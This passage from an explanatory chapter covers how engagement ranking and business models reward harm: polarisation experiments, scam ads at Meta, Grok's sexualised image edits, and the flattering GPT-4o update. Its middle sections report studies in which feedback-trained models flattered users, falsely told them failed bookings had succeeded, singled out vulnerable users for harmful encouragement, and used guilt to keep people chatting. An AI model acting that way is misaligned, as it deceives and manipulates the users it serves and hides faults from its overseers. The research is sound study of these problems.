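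In simulations and in an experiment with hundreds of people, rewarding highlights and personalising the lists made the news people clicked on more extreme and more polarised. The experiment changed both settings at once, so their separate effects can be seen only in the simulations. It also measured clicks, not changes in opinion.

### The incentive to produce them

Publishers and politicians learn what a feed rewards by watching their engagement numbers. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, the company's articles on animals and self-care drew little attention. Peretti said staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

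Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the site.

These accounts are credible evidence that the incentive exists, but less reliable evidence of its size. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, and a political party whose messaging has become more hostile has a reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which may explain some of the rise.

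Generative AI makes it cheaper to act on the same incentive. Suppose one post in a thousand becomes popular enough to earn its maker $100, so that posts earn ten cents on average. Nobody could make a living by spending half an hour on each post, but someone whose AI tools produce a post for one cent would make nine cents of profit on each and could publish thousands a day.

Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image got 40 million views, and Facebook showed many of the images to people who didn't follow the pages. The images were often sentimental or absurd, with subjects such as Jesus, children and log cabins, and many commenters seemed not to realise that the images were fake. Producers of cheap content can therefore get comments by attracting praise from people who believe the images are real, as well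 as by provoking people.

### The incentive to change what users want

A ranking system that predicts only the next click has to work with a user's interests as they are, but one trained to maximise engagement over months might increase engagement more by changing those interests.

For example, suppose a user clicks on ten cooking posts a day, or on six political posts if the feed shows politics instead. After two weeks of politics, the user is hooked and clicks on 14 a day. A system that maximises today's clicks will choose cooking. Over 60 days, cooking brings 600 clicks and politics 728, so a system that maximises the total will choose politics if it can learn this pattern. It can do so from data in which some sequences of posts lead to more clicks than others, without any concept of manipulation.

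Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to spot this incentive before training a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, a network whose nodes include the system's decision, the quantity that it maximises, and relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that one affects the other. A simple feed contains this path:

**posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks**

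"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that, in a causal diagram with a single decision, a system can have an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the quantity the system maximises. In a recommendation system, the user's later opinions are on such a path, so the system may benefit from changing them.

One remedy is to have a separate model predict what the user would click if they still held their original opinions, and to reward the system for those predicted clicks. Changing the user's mind would then bring no reward. But the posts could still change opinions as a side effect, and if the separate model kept learning from the user's latest clicks, the incentive to change the user's mind could return.

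Training a system only on short-term results may not prevent the problem. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news recommender that was rewarded only for its immediate predictions, training several copies in parallel and regularly replacing the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. This selection made the simulated users' interests shift faster and further, because copies that had made their users more predictable scored better. A company might create a similar pressure if it tests versions of its feed for weeks and keeps the one that brings people back most often.

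Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also used simulated users. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised the recommender when those changes differed too much from "safe" ones, such as those that would have happened without its influence. In the simulation, this prevented manipulation while still producing engagement. However, someone has to decide which changes are safe, and a recommender can change preferences without doing harm, as when a music service introduces a listener to jazz.

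Both results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people's interests change. The results show that the incentive can arise and that designers can look for it, but not that any company's feed has learned to exploit it.

### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Experiments on real users test whether a different feed leads to different opinions. In 2020, Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds with chronological ones, and Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking methods on three platforms through a browser extension, so they did not need the companies' permission.

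| Study | Setting | Participants | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, three months in 2020 | 23,391 and 21,373 | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, three months in 2020 | 23,377 | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks in 2023 | 4,965 | More conservative views after switching ranking on, no change after switching it off |
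| Piccardi and colleagues | X, ten days in 2024 | 1,256 | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months in 2024–25 | 9,386 | Gap in feelings between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The Meta studies changed people's feeds but not their opinions. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so turning off ranking is not a simple fix. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticizes the study on the grounds that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud.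 For part of the study, the ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the lack of effect. They randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%, and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president from 33.4% to 40.9%. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

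The researchers think that ranking changed whom people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts if they later switched back. If the researchers are right, an experiment that only turns ranking off, as the one at Meta did, would miss the influence ranking had already had.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who make that choice may react differently to ranking. The algorithm also showed more conservative posts to Democrats and others alike, so the shift may be due to something specific to X in 2023 rather than to engagement ranking in general. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

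Piccardi and colleagues changed the content more directly. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and the researchers counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four. After a three-day baseline, they spent a week moving these posts down in some users' feeds and adding more of them to others'.

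Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of change in American society. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Users who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

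Ranking can also distort what users believe about each other. Bluesky users with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Yet their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

All these trials probably miss some of the effects of ranking. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people gives a newspaper or political party no reason to write differently, whereas a change for everyone, like Facebook's in 2018, does. Opinions may also take longer to change than a trial lasts. Germano and colleagues found signs in their survey data that the effect on extremism was delayed.

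But people choose much of what they see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and rejects the common beliefs that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is high and that algorithms are largely responsible for it. On YouTube, for example, viewers often reach extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations. The results from X complicate this argument, because some of those subscriptions may have begun with a recommendation.

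The evidence that engagement ranking promotes angry political posts is stronger than the evidence that it makes people angrier. The measured effects on people's feelings towards political opponents are about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and several good studies found no effect.

### Ranking by stated preference

A platform could ask people what they want to see instead of inferring it from what they do. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had collected. For each tweet, users had been asked whether they wanted to see others like it, and had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no". The researchers scored these answers 1, 0 and −1, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

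This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's. People said they wanted less hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from their choosing fewer tweets by opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common.

When the researchers broke ties by putting less hostile tweets first, hostility fell sharply without an increase in posts from the user's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so they may have had few civil posts from opponents to choose from. A real platform would have far more posts, but it would have to predict most people's survey answers because few users fill in surveys.

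### Ranking by agreement across groups

Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 40% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans would approve of one post, and 15% of each party would approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 21% against 15%. A system that ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates would rank the second post higher, by 15% to 2%.

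Stray and colleagues tested several methods related to this idea:

| Method | What it did | Change in polarisation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD | Yes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower | No |
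| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower | No |
| Add News | Added reliable news from varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD | Yes |

Diverse Approval, the method closest to pure agreement, was not one of the two that clearly worked, but this is weak evidence against it because the study was too small to rank the five methods. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes a separate experiment in which a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A different algorithm, designed to favour accurate judgement, made participants' factual answers more accurate.

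Stray and colleagues found that the five methods reduced polarisation by an average of 0.027 SD. On a bell curve, that would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, a change that some people would not consider an improvement. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

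The result could also be partly luck. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if none had really changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The similar results from Piccardi and colleagues make luck less likely. Many participants also dropped out. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

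The average effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these methods for everyone. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave creators no reason to write more constructively.

Users reported a slightly worse experience (by 0.038 SD on average), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed, and some people may have missed the posts these replaced. The version of bridging that also demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen users' reported experience. On Bluesky, Brady and colleagues tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement-based feed.

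Time on the platform fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the study's subtitle, "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief, but the researchers don't know why the platforms differed. A company that judged the five methods only by time spent would have reason to adopt most of them on X and reject most of them on Facebook.

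## Business models: when harm pays the operator

A company that sells advertising benefits when people spend more time on its feed, because each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. A company that charges a monthly fee or works for a government has different reasons to tolerate harm. A team can find these reasons before launch with an incentive audit, which records what each party to the product pays, what it earns, which harm would raise its income, and who would bear that harm.

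The table does this for one chatbot under four business models. It leaves out ordinary users, who give money, attention or data but rarely earn anything.

| Business model | Party | Pays | Earns | Harm that would raise its income | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Operator | Computing | A fee for each ad shown or clicked | Needlessly long conversations, biased advice, ads for frauds | Users |
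| Advertising | Advertiser | Ad fees | Sales | False claims about the product | Buyers, honest competitors |
| Flat subscription | Operator | Computing | A monthly fee | Flattery and dependence that keep people subscribed, cheap and careless answers | Users and the people around them |
| Pay-per-use | Operator | Computing | A fee for each message | Padded answers, bulk sales to scammers | Customers, the scammers' victims |
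| Pay-per-use | Business customer | Usage fees | Whatever the output brings in | Spam, fraud, fake companions | The public |
| Government contract | Operator | Computing, staff | A contract fee | Tools for intrusive surveillance | The people whom the agency watches |
| Government contract | Agency | Public money | Results that justify its budget | Wrongful suspicion that it can count as a result | The people whom the agency watches |

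An entry in the fifth column means only that the harm would be profitable, so the team still has to find out whether anyone is causing it.

### One question, four business models

Suppose a user asks a question that the chatbot could answer in one message or draw out over five. Each message costs the operator 1 cent in computing (an invented figure).

| Business model | Income | Operator's gain from one message | Operator's gain from five messages |
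|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 3 cents per message | 2 cents | 10 cents |
| Pay-per-use | 4 cents per message | 3 cents | 15 cents |
| Flat subscription | $20 a month | −1 cent | −5 cents |
| Government contract | A fixed yearly fee | −1 cent | −5 cents |

Operators earn more from longer conversations under both advertising and pay-per-use pricing. A business that pays 20 cents for an answer that should have cost 4 will see the charge on its bill and may change supplier, but people who use a free chatbot get no bill to show them that the conversation was longer than necessary.

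Under a flat subscription, longer conversations cost the operator more but can still raise profit by making renewal more likely. If another month's subscription is worth $10 in profit, spending four cents more on longer conversations breaks even once it raises the chance of renewal by 0.4 percentage points. The most profitable subscriber is therefore someone who feels attached to the chatbot but doesn't use it much. Under a government contract, the official who decides on renewal is usually not the person the system harms, and people under surveillance can't cancel the contract.

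Many operators combine these business models, so a team should repeat the audit for each plan it offers. An operator may have a reason to keep free users on a chatbot for longer and to shorten subscribers' conversations with the same chatbot.

### Scam advertising at Meta

Internal documents on fraudulent ads from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show what an audit of an advertising business can find. Reuters published details of the documents in November 2025. Its articles won a Pulitzer Prize and are reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

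In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Anyone who clicked on one was likely to see more, because the system personalised ads based on users' clicks.

According to the documents, several rules limited what the company did about this:

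- It banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud.
- It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more for their ads.
- In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.
- A small advertiser could collect eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some large ones collected more than 500 strikes and kept their accounts.

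Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers protects honest businesses from mistaken bans. But if Meta had weighed only the two kinds of error, that threshold would imply that banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster continue (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Meta also loses a paying customer with every ban, which is a simpler reason to set the threshold high.

Charging suspected scammers higher ad prices discourages fraud, but it also gives Meta a larger share of the proceeds. If a suspect who used to buy 100 ads at $1 now buys 80 at $1.25, users see a fifth fewer scams and Meta still earns $100. Meta says that in its tests, scam reports fell and overall ad revenue dropped slightly.

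Fines did little to change Meta's financial incentive. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. According to a November 2024 document, that sum almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that it could have done more to stop banned ads. In 2024, 19% of its revenue from these advertisers, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

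Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but would not give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that the China team was always temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

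Stone may be right about the total, since reporters who rely on leaked documents can't be sure what the missing ones would add. But even half the estimate would be $8 billion a year, and he did not explain in his reply why staff had to check how enforcement would affect revenue before going ahead. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

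The scam ads brought in money directly. In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a less direct source of money, its users' approval. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began fully withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

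A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody wants it to. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With user feedback added at a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.04.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", and promised to let such doubts block future launches. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term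 satisfaction.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI was trying to raise revenue, and the quick withdrawal suggests that such blatant flattery was bad for business. Milder flattery may well be profitable. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but people rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it can also reward flattery, because a user who depends on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for years.

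### Grok's edited photographs

The people most at risk from GPT-4o were its users, but users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, harmed other people. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature for editing images with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images of people in eleven days. According to South West Londoner, the estimate includes 23,000 images that appear to show children, and 29% of such images in the sample were still on X on 15 January.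 The group counted swimwear as sexualised (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*), so the images varied widely in severity.

X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image generation on the site to paying users. Critics called this "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Payment details make an abuser easier to trace, but the restriction also made the feature a reason to subscribe, and the women in the photographs still had no say.

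Indonesia and Malaysia quickly blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of global revenue. Two days later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Crowell & Moring reports that the ban applied only where such images are illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make such images on 15 January.

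Musk defended Grok by saying that it refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixes the bug whenever "adversarial hacking" gets around this. But "hacking" hardly describes requests made openly and in such numbers. X has published no figures on the subscriptions or traffic that the feature brought in, so it is unknown whether the company made money from the episode.

### Experiments on training for approval and sales

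About six months before OpenAI's flattering update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on thumbs-up feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. After each round of conversations, they retrained Llama towards the answers these simulated users liked.

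The model soon learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings to good news. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice.

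That last result is the most worrying for an operator, because an average over all users would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to fix the problem. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking.

The users were simulated, and the model was far weaker than current ones, so the experiment can't predict how often a commercial chatbot would do this. It does show that a model can find a vulnerable minority without anyone asking it to.

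El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of these messages. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the messages for problems.

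| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

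Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small. El and Zou's headline figure of a 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. A company that sent ten million pitches would still send 32,000 more misleading ones.

The results are weaker evidence that the deception itself increases sales. After training, Qwen's pitches beat the original model's only 50.5% of the time, even though Qwen misrepresented products 40% more often. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the test didn't separate honest pitches from dishonest ones. Training for sales may make a model less accurate only as a side effect, in which case an operator could correct the fault without losing many customers.

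### Advertising and companionship in chatbots

These questions became more pressing in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. It promised the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 AI answers to shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, such as which phone it would buy, 79% of the time. Google's Gemini did so 7% of the time and the AI summaries in Google Search 2%. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so the confident tone did not reflect a settled judgement. These results are not evidence that advertisers paid for the answers, but a chatbot that already talks like a trusted friend would be a valuable place to advertise.

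A model will favour a sponsor if its operator tells it to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that users could remove this bias in all of them by adding a request of about thirty tokens, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Users also have to suspect a bias before they will try to correct it.

An operator could check its own service with a method from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In its experiments, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a real book after a search or a conversation with a chatbot, which in some versions quietly promoted sponsored titles. The researchers recorded whether people picked a sponsored book, whether they would rather have a dollar than the book, and whether they noticed the persuasion. The dollar offer helps to distinguish a good recommendation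 from a successful sales pitch.

The most direct measurements for companion apps come from two older papers. Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on the Chai app to keep people talking and tested them on groups of 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot answered about two in five with guilt, neediness or some other emotional hook. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger, so a high message count would not have shown that they were enjoying the conversation.

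*Position* (2026) argues that training models on short-term approval also teaches them to confuse emotional support with agreement. It cites conversations in which people grew frightened of their own delusions while the chatbot kept confirming them. The operator of a companion app that charges a monthly fee has an obvious reason not to contradict such users, because they might cancel.

### The incentive not to know

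A company could find many of these harms by studying its own users, but what it finds can later become evidence against it.

In 2020, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings by American school districts allege that Meta then shut the research down, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta said the study's method was flawed. In September 2021, during a scandal over leaked research, Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether the company should stop studying mental-health harms, as Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*.

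Judges have disagreed about whether Meta's lawyers' messages to its researchers are confidential. In Washington, DC, Judge Yvonne Williams found that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove" or "block" parts of their work to limit the company's liability, and ruled that the messages were not confidential (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes the decision). Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. An appeals court let the ruling stand in July 2026. In June, however, a federal magistrate judge had kept similar messages confidential (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

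A company might lose money by studying whether its product is harmful. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of finding that a feature harms teenagers. If it finds harm, the company can remove the feature and lose $50 million in revenue, or keep it and pay $200 million in damages because jurors will see that it knew. The company would choose removal, so commissioning the study costs it an average of $15 million in lost revenue. If it would pay nothing without the study, it is financially better off not commissioning one. But if jurors would award $100 million for the harm anyway, finding the harm and removing the feature saves $50 million. Liability therefore encourages research only if a company also has to pay for harm that it failed to look for.

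### Verdicts, settlements and the suits against OpenAI

Recent cases have made that more likely. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Meta has appealed. The award is trivial for companies of this size, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) describes the case as the first of thousands, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion.

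A New Mexico jury and judge ordered Meta to pay a total of $942 million in a case about misleading the public on child safety. In August, Meta agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, add default time limits and disable "like" counts, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) gives a slightly lower sum and 47 states. At $1.8 billion a year, the payments would be about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, so the design changes may affect its behaviour more than the money. Private cases continue, and in October Meta settled with a teenager mid-trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

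On 14 October 2026, eight states brought similar claims against OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. They rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product's safety. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described "a reckless pursuit of profit".

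OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It will probably also argue that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The states have not yet proved their allegations, and it is hard to show whether, or how much, a chatbot worsened an existing illness.

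A law against misleading claims can lead a company to publish research that contradicts its advertising, since the research is dangerous to the company only while it stays secret. But the company can also protect itself by stopping the research or promising less. It can't escape liability for a harmful design as easily in these ways, but Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, warns that such liability could lead websites to monitor users for signs of vulnerability and show vulnerable users something different.

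### What else makes safety pay

Concern for its reputation can make an operator fix a harmful product faster than a court could. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days, without a court order. But users have to notice a fault before they can complain, and ChatGPT's flattery was conspicuous. If a model flattered only a susceptible 2% of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, its operator's reputation might never suffer.

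Business customers can demand more than individuals because they pay more and test what they buy. An accounting firm, for example, doesn't want a model that praises its mistakes. But customers mostly demand protection for themselves. In 2022, Meta told its staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams might upset advertisers. Ordinary people who lost their savings to other scams had no comparable influence.

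Insurance could reward care more evenly. If a chatbot company has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million claim, covering it costs an insurer $2 million a year on average. Safety testing that halved the risk could cut the premium by about $1 million, so the company would gain from any testing that cost less than that. This requires insurers who can estimate the risk and will take it on. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. A company without cover pays for the harm it causes only if a victim sues and wins, and it gets no discount for being careful.

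## Changing a design so that misuse pays less

Vallor's exercise ends by asking how a team can remove the rewards that its design offers to abusers. The team doesn't have to remove a reward completely. To deter someone who misuses a system for money, it only has to make the average attempt lose money. An attempt pays when:

**chance of success × gain > cost + expected penalty**

The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches the abuser, multiplied by what the abuser would then lose.

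Suppose a swindler with a cloned voice has a 1% chance of getting $4,000 from each phone call, so each call brings in $40 on average. If a call costs $5 and carries an expected penalty of $10, the swindler earns $25 per call. If the voice-cloning company raises the cost of a call to $32, the swindler loses $2 per call and has a reason to stop. The table shows how much each factor would have to change, on its own, to make the calls unprofitable.

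| Term | At present | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.375% |
| Gain | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost | $5 | $30 |
| Expected penalty | $10 | $35 |

A safeguard that halves the chance of success would still leave the swindler $5 of profit per call. It would halve the harm from the same number of calls, but a measure that makes the calls unprofitable also reduces the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula.

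Two modest measures, an identity check and quick detection of abuse, can achieve this together. If a fake verified account costs $270 and the company bans it after ten calls, the cost per call rises by $27, from $5 to $32. If the ban comes only after 100 calls, the account adds $2.70 per call, and the swindler still makes more than $22 on each. An identity check is therefore worth much more to a company that detects abuse quickly.

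The condition is less useful for stalkers and others who don't want money, or for hackers who make someone else pay.

### What each change alters, and how well it works

| Design change | Term it mainly alters | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting data, or dropping a feature | Gain | Another source of the same data or tool |
| Identity checks | Cost and expected penalty | Fake, bought or stolen identities |
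| Rate limits | Cost, because abuse on a large scale needs more accounts | More accounts |
| Access for vetted users only | Chance of success for everyone else | A vetted user's login |
| Logs and required reasons | Expected penalty | A false reason |
| Detection and bans | Chance of success and cost | New accounts, or another service |

Not storing data is the most reliable of these, because nobody can misuse or demand data that isn't there. Google used to store many users' location histories on its servers, and American police began using warrants to identify everyone who had been near a crime. Google received 11,554 such warrants in 2020. In December 2023 it announced that it would move the histories onto users' own phones, so it would have nothing to hand over. The change also deprives police of leads in serious cases.

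The harder an identity is to fake, the better an identity check works. Kurt Thomas and colleagues (2014) bought thousands of phone-verified Google accounts from underground sellers over ten months. When the sellers found free internet phone numbers that passed the check, the price of an account fell by 30% to 40%. The fall continued until Google penalised the phone carriers that sellers abused most. A company can use the underground price of its accounts as a rough measure of whether its check is working.

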